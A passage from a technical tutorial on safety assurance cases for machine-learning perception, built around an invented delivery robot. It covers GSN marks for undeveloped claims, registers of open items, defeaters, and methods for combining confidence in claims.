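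| SMIRK rarely misses a pedestrian repeatedly. | At most 1% of sequences | 2.3% with the safety cage | The test used the limit in the requirement. | It used 3%, so the evidence counts against the claim. |
| SMIRK rarely makes false detections. | At most 0.1% per image | 0.015% with the safety cage | The objects in the test resemble those on a road. | The verification set contained only cubes and pyramids. |
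| The stop-sign detector finds signs within 80 m. | At least 95% of frames | mAP of at least 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5 | The adapted German images resemble British roads. | A mAP of 0.9 is possible with only 90% of signs found. |
| Two cameras rarely miss the same vehicle. | At most about 2% | Recall of 0.85 for each camera | Both recall figures come from conditions like those in service. | Without a joint test, the rate could be as high as 15%. |

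## Recording undeveloped sub-cases and keeping the case current

An evidence table covers only the claims that have evidence. The delivery robot's safety case also contains claims about localisation, timing, tracking and security that nobody has worked on yet. An unfinished safety case can still be useful if its readers can see what is missing and judge how much it matters.

### Five kinds of open claim

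A claim can lack full support in several ways, and each calls for a different response. The examples come from the invented robot.

| State | Meaning | Example | Mark in GSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeveloped | The claim has no argument or evidence beneath it yet. | The detector rarely loses track of a pedestrian. | Hollow diamond below the goal |
| Assumed | The writer asserts the claim and does not plan to support it. | Nobody rides on the robot. | Oval with an A |
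| Argued in another module | The support exists, but in a different part of the case. | The brakes hold on every slope on campus. | Away goal |
| Supported but open to doubt | The claim has evidence, and somebody has a reason to question it. | The reviewers noticed every detector error. | Dashed arrow from the objection |
| Accepted as residual doubt | A responsible person knows about the doubt and has accepted it. | The reviewers may overlook up to 3% of errors. | No symbol |

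Most of these symbols come from the *GSN Community Standard* (2021), maintained by the Safety-Critical Systems Club's Assurance Case Working Group. Writers can put the hollow diamond on a goal or a strategy to mark it as undeveloped. *Model Elements in GSN*, the manual for Astah's diagram editor, gives the symbol the same meaning. *Syntax in YAML*, the documentation for a tool that draws GSN diagrams from text files, adds the rule that a goal can't be both undeveloped and supported.

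That rule is sensible, but it means the diamond can't mark a goal that is missing some of its sub-claims. If a writer supports "the detector is reliable" with claims about classification, localisation and timing but forgets tracking, the goal looks finished. To show the gap, the writer has to add the tracking claim and put the diamond on it.

GSN marks placeholders, such as P_req before anybody has calculated its value, separately from undeveloped goals. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) distinguishes a placeholder, which needs a concrete value, from an undeveloped goal, which needs an argument. *ACCESS* (2024), which covers engineering systems around their assurance cases, merges the two by explaining an undeveloped element as one that "needs to be instantiated". The difference matters at delivery because the standard requires writers to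 replace placeholders in the final argument, except in repetitive arguments that come with a table of values. The rule doesn't cover undeveloped goals, so a delivered case may still contain many of them.

Assumptions are also easy to misuse. An assumption and an undeveloped goal both lack support, but the writer must still provide it for the undeveloped goal. Changing the diamond on "tracking fails at most once in 10,000 encounters" to an A makes the diagram look complete without changing the risk. Adelard's guide to GSN for the ASCE drawing tool suggests using assumptions to indicate uncertainty or claims that another party will address. Readers of such a diagram can't tell from the symbol whether anyone is working on the claim.

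When the support for a claim is in another module, an away goal repeats the claim word for word and names that module. The standard has another marker for goals to be supported by a module the writer has not yet specified, and forbids combining it with the diamond. The written summaries of CAE in the two 2021 templates describe no equivalent of the diamond, so a sub-case node can look the same whether its module contains 50 pages of argument or nothing. The simplest fix is to write "undeveloped" in the node.

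The symbols for doubt are more recent. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) introduces a dashed arrow for objections and a cross for a goal that an objection has defeated. It includes no symbol for accepted doubt, so the writer needs to add a note saying who accepted the doubt, when and why.

### What the published template leaves open

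Dong and colleagues describe their template as complete "vertically" but incomplete "horizontally". A chain of methods connects the top claim, "the system is acceptably safe", to the tests of the classifier, but many of the neighbouring branches are empty. The chain shows that the methods fit together, although P_req is still a placeholder in it. However, one finished branch can't establish the top claim, because a split supports the claim above it only if all the sub-claims are true.

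They give two general reasons for the empty branches. Either other researchers have already studied the claim, or it is hard to argue in general and needs expert judgement in each case. They describe localisation, timing and tracking as future work.

| Open item | Reason | What a developer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness of the density estimator (SubC11-C3.2 and C3.3) | Studied elsewhere | Apply general guidance on learned models to this estimator. |
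| Ability of the team and quality of the code | Studied elsewhere | Use conventional software assurance. |
| The seven assumptions of the reliability assessment model | Case-by-case judgement | Justify each one for the application. |
| Adequacy of the fault tree (SubC8) | Outside the paper's scope | Check for missing hazards and shared failures. |
| Security, interpretability and other properties (SubC9) | Omitted to concentrate on reliability | Decide which properties matter and support a claim about each. |
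| Localisation, timing and tracking | Future work | Define a measure like pmi for each and test it. |

Dong and colleagues don't assign SubC8 or SubC9 to either of their general reasons. SubC8 probably needs case-by-case judgement, because a fault tree depends on how the particular machine works. In SubC9, security and interpretability need different approaches. For security, a developer can start from PAS 11281, which Bloomfield and colleagues recommend. It is a British specification on security risks that could compromise the safety of connected vehicles. For interpretability, the developer first has to decide what the safety case needs it for, such as investigating accidents.

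A claim described as "studied elsewhere" may still have no argument in another module. For the density estimator, Dong and colleagues refer to a general survey of machine-learning assurance by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson. The survey can't contain an argument about an estimator that a developer has yet to build, so the claim remains undeveloped until that developer writes one.

### What the gaps do to the top claim

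The robot's fault tree allows perception to fail in 5 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters. Localisation, timing and tracking hold 3 × 10⁻⁴ of this allowance, and the case contains no evidence about any of them. Even if classification were perfect, nothing in the case would rule out tracking that fails every time. Only the proximity stop and the pedestrian could then prevent a collision:

1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 1 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter

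This is 2,000 times the tolerable 5 × 10⁻⁸. At 20 encounters an hour, the robot would hit someone about every 500 hours, or every six weeks if it works 12 hours a day.

A real tracker is unlikely to be that bad, but the team needs evidence before it can use a lower figure. A short test helps a lot, at least if the proximity stop fails independently of the detector. In the table, classification uses its full allowance of 2 × 10⁻⁴, except in the first row, where the classification figure makes no difference.

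| Limit shown for localisation, timing and tracking, each | Failure-free encounters at 95% confidence | Collision probability per encounter | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 |

The first 299 encounters take 15 hours and reduce the calculated risk by a factor of 33. But the test provides no benefit if the stop fails in 10% of the cases where perception fails. The formula then gives 0.03 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is higher than the 1 × 10⁻⁴ that follows from the stop's overall failure rate alone.

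Testing each function against its own small share is also inefficient. The team could instead count any perception failure as an error and test the total against 5 × 10⁻⁴, which takes only 5,990 failure-free encounters. The classification claim already requires 14,978 encounters, and these could also support the claim about perception as a whole if the team records the pedestrians' true positions and the complete tracks. The team would first have to define failure for each function.

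### Restricting the robot or the claim

Until the team has the evidence, it can restrict where the robot works, but the restriction has to be severe. At 1 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter, the robot can have at most one encounter every 100 hours and still meet the hourly target. It could work in a fenced yard at night, but not among students. Driving more slowly would make collisions less harmful, but the target is a collision rate, so the team would first have to restate it in terms of injuries.

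An attendant with a stop button could let the robot work among people. The attendant would have to prevent all but 1 in 2,000 of the collisions that the other safeguards do not prevent, and the team would need evidence for that figure too.

Relying on the proximity stop alone is much less promising. It would have to fail no more than once in two million demands, but the supplier's figure is once in 1,000. Demonstrating the stricter rate would take about six million demands without a failure.

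During development, a team can also, as is normal, withhold the top claim and make a narrower one, such as "the robot is acceptably safe for trials in the fenced yard". Loba and colleagues adopt a scheme by the safety researcher Tim Kelly with preliminary, interim and operational versions of the case. Only the operational version, completed before the machine enters service, needs complete evidence. An interim case can have open branches, but the developer shouldn't use it to justify normal service.

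### A register of open items

A register lists an owner and a closing condition for each open item. This example, for the robot, is entirely invented.

| Identifier | Claim | Reason open | Owner | Evidence needed | Interim restriction | Closing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubC8 | The fault tree is adequate, and the stop fails for at most 1 in 1,000 missed pedestrians. | Needs judgement about this robot | Safety manager | Outside review and staged encounters | Fenced yard only | Reviewers find no missing branch, and the stop works in 2,995 staged encounters. |
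| SubC9-S | Outsiders cannot alter the detector or its images. | Studied elsewhere, not yet applied | Security engineer | Threat analysis and attack tests | No remote updates | Outside testers find no way in during a 20-day attempt. |
| SubC9-I | Engineers can find out why the detector missed a pedestrian. | Needs judgement about this robot | Machine-learning lead | Logs and stored images | No operation after an unexplained miss | Engineers explain at least 18 of 20 planted faults. |
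| LOC | Boxes are accurate enough for the planner, except in 1 in 10,000 encounters. | Future work in the template | Perception lead | Measured positions of pedestrians | Fenced yard only | No failures in 29,956 encounters |
| TIM | The first correct box appears in time, except in 1 in 10,000 encounters. | Future work in the template | Perception lead | Time-stamped video | Fenced yard only | No failures in 29,956 encounters |
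| TRK | Tracks last long enough for the planner, except in 1 in 10,000 encounters. | Future work in the template | Tracking lead | Complete recordings of encounters | Fenced yard only | No failures in 29,956 encounters |

The team could instead use the test of 5,990 encounters for all of the last three rows, and would then replace them with one row about perception as a whole. The register has no row for the density estimator because the robot's case uses direct testing. A team that uses the reliability assessment model would need to add that row.

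The robot must be able to fail the closing test. If the test were "further analysis of tracking", the owner could close the item whatever the analysis found. The security test has no failure rate because an attacker chooses the most damaging input rather than drawing one at random from the operational profile, so twenty days without a successful attack is weaker evidence than it may look.

A large case can have hundreds of goals, so software that finds the undeveloped ones is useful. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025) provides a machine-readable version of the GSN standard, and a team that stores its case in this form could search for undeveloped goals automatically. People would still have to supply the owner, restriction and closing test for each one.

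### Changes that reopen finished branches

A finished branch of the safety case stays finished only while the conditions it depends on hold. A change can undermine evidence that was sound when the team collected it, even evidence that seems unrelated to the change.

| Change | What reopens | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the detector | The detector's test results, and the stop's failure rate for missed pedestrians | The tolerable collision rate |
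| A new camera | The same results, and the size at which an object counts as born | The tolerable collision rate |
| Deliveries after dark | The match between the test images and the operational profile | Results for daylight alone |
| Twice as many encounters an hour | P_req, which falls from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ | The error count from the test |

Retraining affects the figure for the proximity stop because the new detector may miss different people. If the old detector mostly missed tall people in dark clothes and the new one misses small children, the old staged encounters didn't test the stop with the people the new detector misses. In the last row, neither the robot nor the detector changes. The 14,978 failure-free encounters still support a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, but that limit is no longer strict enough.

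It helps to write these conditions next to each piece of evidence. The robot's test report, for example, might be valid only for detector version 3.1 with the original camera, up to 20 encounters an hour and 5% darkness. When one of these conditions no longer holds, the evidence expires and the claim it supports goes back into the register.

Bloomfield and colleagues have a separate template for change, with a branch for each of three claims: the agreed changes are adequate, the team implements and deploys them correctly, and the organisation has suitable procedures for handling change. Before approving an update, the team compares the risk of making it with the risk of leaving the system alone, since keeping a detector with a known flaw may be more dangerous than replacing it. The team should also identify early which evidence the change will invalidate. After making the change, the team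 updates the safety case and has it approved again.

For a retrained network, the template calls for regression tests to show that the new version performs as well as the old one. These tests can reveal obvious damage, but a test with few inputs can miss a serious decline. If retraining raised the robot's pmi tenfold, from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³, the detector would still have a 14% chance of classifying 1,000 random test inputs without an error.

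Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest introducing updates in phases, starting with limited use. This exposes fewer people to a bad update, but different versions then operate at the same time, and the case has to show that they interact safely. For example, two robots running different versions might meet on a narrow path and each predict that the other will give way.

The procedures may themselves need to change, for instance when a new law requires accident reports. The template therefore includes claims about updating the procedures, but none about revising that update process, because this would lead to an endless series of claims.

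### Dynamic assurance cases

In a dynamic assurance case, software updates parts of the argument with data from operation. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* applies the idea to programs that adapt their behaviour while running. Dong and colleagues see great potential in dynamic assurance cases for their reliability assessment model. They propose recalculating the distance between classes as new labelled data arrive, and dividing the input space again if that distance has changed significantly. They would also re-estimate the operational profile from incoming data, and use a separate method to detect sudden changes.

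This approach works better for updating numbers than for updating reasoning. Software can recalculate how often the robot works in the dark, but a person still has to notice that the fault tree has no branch for a new kind of accident.

Loba and colleagues treat maintaining a safety argument as ongoing human work. In their life cycle, a team starts with a baseline, develops the argument together with the vehicle, and continues to monitor and update it after deployment. They oppose writing the argument at the end of development, partly because a team that collects evidence first tends to build its argument around whatever it has. The same bias could affect maintenance if a team monitors what its sensors already record instead of what the claims depend on.

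### Monitoring and unfamiliar inputs

For the robot, changes in operating conditions are much easier to detect than changes in the error rate. In the earlier example, the share of encounters in the dark rose from 5% to 20%, which more than doubled pmi. At 240 encounters a day, that is a rise from 12 to 48, which a light sensor could reveal within a day or two. Misclassifications would rise from about one every three weeks to one every nine days. The team would need months to be sure of the difference, and would have to find the errors first.

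Other changes are harder to measure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews methods for recognising inputs that a system is not prepared for. It distinguishes the conditions engineers designed the system for from the part of those conditions that the network has learned. For a car designed for the European market, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the design conditions. A rare European sign is within them, but the training data may contain too few images of it for the network to learn it. The car could use a map to detect that it has left Europe, but a map would not help it detect a sign that the network has not learned.

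Covariate shift occurs when the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for each input doesn't. In the formula for pmi, Op(x) changes while I(x) stays the same. A change in the environment can cause this, as when a detector trained on daytime images is used at night. Changes in the machine can also cause it. For example, a camera may start to produce blurred images, or its mounting may wear and let it vibrate. The safety case should therefore not assume that a camera's condition is unchanged just because nobody has replaced it.

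A monitor for unfamiliar inputs needs its own claims and evidence. If it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images and checks 30 a second, it will raise a false alarm about every three seconds, and the robot will hardly move. If the team makes it less sensitive, it will miss more unfamiliar inputs. When the monitor raises an alarm, the robot should slow down, because the unfamiliar object may be a person. SMIRK's safety cage instead rejected the construction worker as an input it didn't recognise.

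Hodge and colleagues recommend logging any violation that would invalidate the safety case. They also want an update strategy that specifies the immediate response to an alarm, how to assess its effect and how to correct the problem. For the robot's darkness limit, the exact threshold is 5.3%, the share of dark encounters at which the example's pmi reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the robot exceeds it, the immediate response could be to stop deliveries at dusk. The team would then reopen the classification claim in the register and keep the robot in daylight until a new test, with the right share of dark encounters, meets the limit.

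## Challenging the case and judging confidence in it

An up-to-date safety case can still be wrong. The engineers who wrote it have usually spent months on the detector, want the robot to enter service, and know the argument too well to notice its gaps. Somebody has to look for reasons to doubt the case, called defeaters, and then judge how much confidence in it remains.

### Contradicting a claim and undercutting its support

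Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for it. Suppose a safety case claims that a robot's detector classified all 14,978 test inputs correctly. If a reviewer finds a stored image in which the detector labelled a pedestrian as a litter bin, that rebuts the claim. If the reviewer finds instead that the person who trained the detector also checked the results, the claim may still be true, but the test report is weaker evidence for it.

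Here are more invented examples for the robot:

| Claim | Rebutting defeater | Undercutting defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The detector recognises pedestrians at night. | It missed two people in a recorded night trial. | All the night images come from one well-lit street. |
| The proximity stop fails for at most 1 in 1,000 missed pedestrians. | It failed in 3 of 50 staged encounters. | The supplier tested it with cardboard boxes. |
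| The test images are a random sample of birth frames. | 2% of them are from after dark, compared with 5% in service. | The engineer who chose them had already seen the detector's results. |

If a rebutting defeater is correct, the claim or the robot has to change, but better evidence alone can remove an undercutting defeater.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives an example of undercutting that applies well to perception. A team has thoroughly checked its test oracle, which is whatever decides if a test result is correct, but it did so on the previous version of the system, and the requirements have changed a little since then. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the check worthless as evidence until the team knows more about the changes. For the robot, the oracle is the group of people who look for missed pedestrians. If the team tested their vigilance before adding wheelchair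 users to the labelling guide, it doesn't know whether they notice missed wheelchair users.

### Raising and answering a defeater

A reviewer can begin with a vague doubt, such as "something is wrong with this step". To become useful, the doubt needs a specific claim, attached to a particular node of the case, and support of its own:

```
RSC2: The test inputs are independent draws from the robot's
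      operational profile.
  Defeater D1: The test included no encounters in rain.
    Evidence: Weather records for the test dates.
```

Under the approach in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), RSC2 counts as unsupported while D1 is unresolved, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the claim that the robot is safe. These claims do not count as false, because the detector may still work well in rain. Similarly, a false sub-claim makes the claim above it unsupported rather than false, because the higher claim may still be true.

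The team can refute D1 with evidence against it or with a second defeater that challenges it. For example, the weather station might have been broken, and the robot's own video might show rain as often as in normal service. RSC2 then stands, and the team keeps the exchange on file for later reviewers who have the same doubt. If the team can't refute D1, it has to change the argument, the detector or the conditions of use, unless the consequences are small enough to accept D1 as a residual doubt.

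Often the answer to a doubt is only partial. Suppose that the weather records are correct, that 5% of the robot's encounters happen in rain, and that the team now adds 600 failure-free encounters in rain. These show with 95% confidence that the error rate in rain is at most about 0.5%. The possible contribution to pmi is 0.05 × 0.005 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is more than the P_req of 2 × 10⁻⁴, so nobody should accept the doubt yet. If the team also suspends deliveries whenever rain is forecast, and unexpected showers account for 0.1% of encounters, the contribution falls to 5 × 10⁻⁶, a fortieth of P_req. To keep the total within P_req, the team would need about 370 more encounters in the main test.

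Bloomfield and Rushby would probably call this a minor doubt, which is below the threshold for concern but could matter in combination with others. Forty like it would use up the whole limit. A group of minor doubts is manageable if its total stays below the threshold. Doubts are negligible if even large numbers of them wouldn't matter, as with warnings about code layout. A doubt that exceeds the threshold by itself is significant, and the team has to remove or reduce it.

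### A taxonomy of defeaters and a card for recording them

Reviewers tend to find the flaws they have seen before. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, tried to broaden the search by collecting defeaters from work published between 2004 and 2024. Two of the researchers independently sorted the defeaters into seven categories. Their examples concern small drones, and the last column adapts the idea to the robot.

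| Category | Drone example | Similar doubt about the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The drone receives a signal on the ground, so it will receive one in the air. | The detector works in the car park, so it will work on the footpaths. |
| Context | Strong wind drains the battery. | Low sun dazzles the camera. |
| Validity of evidence | The training data lack wind patterns around tall buildings. | The test images lack umbrellas. |
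| Requirements | The diagnostics do not check the communications system. | No requirement covers someone lying on the path. |
| Structure | The transmitter has no backup. | One power supply feeds the camera and the proximity stop. |
| Attack | Somebody jams the radio link. | Somebody wears a pattern designed to fool the detector. |
| Uncertainty | Spurious sensor data lead to missed obstacles. | Nobody knows how the detector treats unfamiliar costumes. |

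The sample is only six safety arguments from ten papers, one of them the team's own work on drones. The categories also overlap. A lack of umbrellas in the test images could be a problem of evidence, requirements or context, so the table is more useful for prompting ideas than for counting defeaters by type.

The argument "the drone is safe because its last 100 flights succeeded" is weak because 100 flights are too few. If the flights are independent and representative, we can validly conclude that the failure rate is at most about 3% per flight, but that is not very reassuring. Gohar and colleagues classify the argument as the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that past random events change future ones, but learning from past successes is the basis of all reliability testing.

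The same group addressed record-keeping a year later. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater and turned them into a form. Besides an identifier, type, version, date and status, it has six questions. This is how the robot's team might fill it in:

| Question | What to record | Entry for D1 |
|---|---|---|
| What? | The affected node, the defeater and its source | RSC2. No test encounters in rain, according to weather records. |
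| Why? | The rationale, assumptions and severity | Drops on the lens may hide people. This could exceed P_req. |
| Who? | The expertise of the people, or the tools used | An outside reviewer with experience of cameras |
| When? | The trigger, frequency and stage of life | Any shower during service |
| Where? | The component and operating conditions | The camera and detector, on all outdoor routes |
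| How? | The remedy, its limits and the remaining risk | No deliveries when rain is forecast. Unexpected showers add up to 5 × 10⁻⁶. |

Filling in a card puts a problem's cause and remedy on one page, so a reviewer can see when they don't match. In a published example, a drone combines radar, a camera and radio signals from other aircraft to avoid collisions. When these sources disagree, the drone may switch back and forth between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The card lists partly hidden objects and radar clutter among the causes of the disagreement. The proposed remedy is to stop the camera from pointing towards the sun, which could reduce glare but wouldn't help with clutter.

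### The standard that Assurance 2.0 sets

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 keeps the claims, arguments, evidence and five blocks of CAE, but sets a stricter standard for accepting a case. The reviewer must be confident that the case is indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. An indefeasible case can still contain doubts, as long as people have found them, examined them and decided what to do about each one.

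Reasoning steps should be deductive wherever possible to reach this standard. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that if the sub-claims support the claim above them but don't entail it, either the step is a fallacy or a sub-claim is missing, and the gap might hide a safety flaw. During early development, the writer can add a side-claim such as "something is missing here", which makes the step formally complete while marking the gap that still needs to be filled.

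Concluding that a detector is reliable because it passed a long test is an inductive step. The robot's claim R1 avoids this step by including the probability in the claim and stating in side-claims what must be true for the calculation to work. All the uncertainty remains, but it is now in side-claims such as RSC2, where reviewers know to look for it.

It is less clear whether a learned detector can meet the full standard. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how the system works, and nobody understands a neural network that well. Their 2024 paper mainly covers conventional systems such as flight controls. A team could make every step of its argument deductive and still be unable to rule out that the detector misses pedestrians wearing some ordinary coat. The proximity stop is a better candidate for the full standard because engineers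 can explain why it works.

Assurance 2.0 uses three perspectives to judge confidence in a case. The positive perspective covers the soundness of the reasoning and the strength of the evidence, the negative perspective covers the search for defeaters, and the residual perspective covers the risk from accepted doubts.

Evidence is strong if it would be likely when the claim is true and unlikely when it is false. I. J. Good measured the weight of evidence as the logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities. Suppose the robot's detector has a pmi of either 2 × 10⁻⁵ or 2 × 10⁻³. The chance of no errors on 100 test inputs is 99.8% at the lower pmi and 82% at the higher one, a ratio of only 1.2. With 1,000 inputs the ratio is about 7, and with 3,000 it is about 380, so a reviewer needs to know the number of inputs as well as the score.

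### Combining confidence in several claims

Suppose the team is 95% confident in each of four claims, about classification, localisation, timing and tracking, and the robot needs all four to be true. In the worst case, the doubts don't overlap and add up to 4 × 5% = 20%, which leaves 80% confidence that all four are true. If the claims are independent, that confidence is 0.95⁴ ≈ 81.5%.

To hold all four with 95% confidence whatever the overlap, the team can allow each a quarter of the 5% doubt. Each claim then needs 98.75% confidence, which makes the classification test longer:

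n ≥ ln 0.0125 / ln 0.9998, so n = 21,908

That is 21,908 failure-free encounters instead of 14,978, or about 1,095 hours instead of 749. Assuming independence would save fewer than 100 encounters.

This calculation treats the confidence level of a test as a degree of belief. The two are almost equal if the assessor considered every value of pmi from 0 to 1 equally likely before the test. A team that wants only the classical guarantee doesn't need the longer test. If one of the four error rates is above its limit, that function has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test, so the robot has at most a 5% chance of passing all four. Testing perception as a whole, which takes 5,990 encounters, also avoids the problem.

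Doubt about a side-claim can matter more than the length of the test. If the team is only 90% confident in RSC2, the longer test raises its confidence in the classification claim from 0.9 × 95% = 85.5% to 0.9 × 98.75% = 88.9%. The extra 350 hours would probably be better spent checking whether the test conditions match the real ones.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend adding doubts or multiplying confidences as a general method, because the resulting confidence keeps falling as the case grows. Multiplying the confidences of a hundred independent pieces of evidence, each at 99%, would give only 37% confidence in the top claim, and deleting some of the evidence would raise this figure. They now choose the formula according to how the sub-claims relate to the main claim. The examples in the last column are invented.

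| Relationship | Calculation | Four sub-claims at 95% | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and the overlap of the doubts is unknown. | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 80% | Classification, localisation, timing and tracking |
| All must be true, and the doubts are independent. | Product of the confidences | 81.5% | The same four, if no single mistake could affect two of them |
| Each covers its own share of the risk. | Weighted average | 95% | Daylight, dusk, night and fog |
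| Each supports the whole claim, for largely the same reasons. | Highest confidence | 95% | Four reports on the same test images |
| Each supports the whole claim by an independent route. | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.9994% | Four unrelated methods of checking |

The same four inputs give anything from 80% to almost certainty, so a reviewer should question the choice of formula before questioning the inputs.

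The average is the easiest to misuse. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest it for splits by hazard or by component, and a writer could treat the robot's four functions as such a split. But if confidence is 99% in three of them and 50% in tracking, the average is 87%, while confidence that all four are true can't exceed 50%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply to a similar example that a claim this weak would fail the check for soundness before anyone calculated anything. That answers the 50% case, but a reviewer might well accept the tracking claim at 90%, and the average would then be 97%, still above the maximum of 90%.

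Multiplying the confidence in each step gives the exact confidence in the whole claim when each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) consider a claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer must detect a new cyber attack (48% confidence), then update the safety case (81%) and then take the system offline (56%), so confidence in the claim is about 22%. Adding the doubts instead gives 115%, so the lower limit on confidence is 0%, which is safe but useless for a decision.

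Even a correct confidence figure leaves out how bad it would be to be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby use this formula for the overall risk:

R = P_ok × R_ok + (1 − P_ok) × R_not ok

P_ok is confidence in the argument, R_ok is the risk if the argument is right, and R_not ok is the risk if it is wrong. Suppose the team is 95% confident that the robot meets its target of 5 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per encounter. Suppose also that if the team is wrong, perception fails in 1 encounter in 100, so the collision rate is 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 5 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁶ = 9.75 × 10⁻⁸, almost twice the target. About half of that risk comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong.

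### Counts, networks, belief functions and plain judgement

Counting resolved defeaters is the simplest way to express confidence. A result of 8|10 means the team has resolved eight of the ten known defeaters. The count shows progress, but it gives the same weight to a spelling mistake and an untested brake. A team could raise 8|10 to 98|100 by inventing 90 trivial objections and answering them. Gohar and colleagues call this "defeater hacking" and accept that their cards can't prevent it.

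A Bayesian network handles dependencies better. Each node represents an uncertain quantity, such as whether the reviewers notice errors, and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. The assessor supplies probabilities, and software calculates how a test result should change them. Because a safety case doesn't record all these dependencies, somebody has to design the network by hand.

In an example where the test oracle may be wrong, Bloomfield and Rushby report that an incorrect system has a 33.07% chance of passing its tests, falling to 13.33% if the team first makes sure the specification is testable. But their table of inputs has an incorrect system passing 5% of the time with a correct oracle and 30% with a bad one, so no mixture of the two can reach 33.07%. The printed inputs give about 14% and 8%, so the two decimal places in the published figures suggest an accuracy they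 don't have. Entering roughly 86% instead of 30% reproduces both published figures, so someone probably made a mistake when setting up the model. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that they made up the inputs and that the relationships matter more than the values, and checking the specification still helps a good deal with the corrected figures.

Dempster-Shafer theory separates doubt from ignorance. Suppose a blurred camera image of a traffic light justifies assigning 0.5 to "red", 0.3 to "red or yellow" and 0.2 to "any colour". The belief that the light is red is 0.5. Its plausibility, which is 1 minus the belief that it is some other colour, is 1, because none of the evidence rules out red. An assessor with no evidence can report ignorance instead of inventing a probability of 50%. Combining several sources is difficult, and researchers have proposed many competing rules for doing it.

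Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 methods of calculating confidence, most of them based on Bayesian networks or on Dempster-Shafer and related theories, and got implausible results from all of them. When they cut confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01% in one network, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute such results to judging the logic and the strength of a case in one calculation. In Assurance 2.0, a reviewer would reject the case for its incomplete hazard list before calculating confidence.

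Plain judgement avoids these problems, but people can understand the same words differently. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" in different ways. Two reviewers who both call a detector "adequately reliable" may likewise disagree by a factor of ten without noticing.

Practitioners mostly prefer judgement to numerical methods. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people with experience of real cases. They most often relied on peer review, defeaters and checklists. No more than two mentioned any one of Assurance 2.0, Bayesian networks or Dempster-Shafer theory. Some doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number", or that the numerical methods were trustworthy. Nineteen interviews can't show how common these views are across industries, and the popularity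 of peer review doesn't show that it is effective. But reviewers are still likely to ignore a calculated confidence figure submitted with a case.

### Criticisms of safety cases

The most fundamental objection to safety cases is confirmation bias. Writers may assume that the system is safe and then collect reasons to support that assumption, as Haddon-Cave warned in the Nimrod review. Searching for defeaters should help, though the same people may search half-heartedly. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a separate team write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. That team has an easier task because one strong defeater is enough. However, an entirely independent countercase may raise many irrelevant points, and its usefulness was still untested in 2020.

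A related technique tries to refute the claim "the system is unsafe" instead of arguing that "the system is safe". The two approaches are logically equivalent, but listing every way a detector could be unsafe may make people think more critically. Engineers have used the technique on the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

Many engineers also regard assurance as paperwork that follows the real work of design. A team that draws the diagram after choosing the camera, network and routes can only use it to defend those choices. Bloomfield and Rushby, like Loba and colleagues, propose developing the case alongside the design. For the robot, an early fault tree would have shown that shared failures make the detector's target 100 times stricter, while the team could still choose a different proximity sensor. The team benefits only if managers are willing to change the design when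 the argument does not support it.

Critics of numerical confidence say it gives a false sense of precision. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, engineers worried about how its seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that made the risk look too small. Defenders say rough numbers are good for comparisons. If doubling the doubt about the test images changes the result more than doubling the doubt about tracking, the team knows to work on the test images first, even if both figures are guesses.

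There is little evidence so far that any of these remedies helps reviewers find more flaws. Gohar and colleagues left user studies of both the taxonomy and the cards to future work. Bloomfield and Rushby mention several experiments and surveys, but say these explored users' opinions and experiences. Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by planting 20 known flaws in a safety case, giving one group of reviewers a CAE diagram and another group the same argument in prose, and counting the flaws each group finds.

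### A reviewer's checklist

1. Compare the detector version, camera, routes and weather in the top claim with those in the test reports. Any difference needs a side-claim.
2. For each split, try to describe a collision that could happen with every sub-claim true.
3. Recalculate P_req on the assumption that the other safeguards fail when the detector does.
4. Find out who looked for missed pedestrians, how many errors they overlook, and whether a pedestrian with no box counts as an error.
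5. Ask for the results of every test, including those that earlier versions failed.
6. Trace at least three limits from the requirements to the reports, and check that the numbers match.
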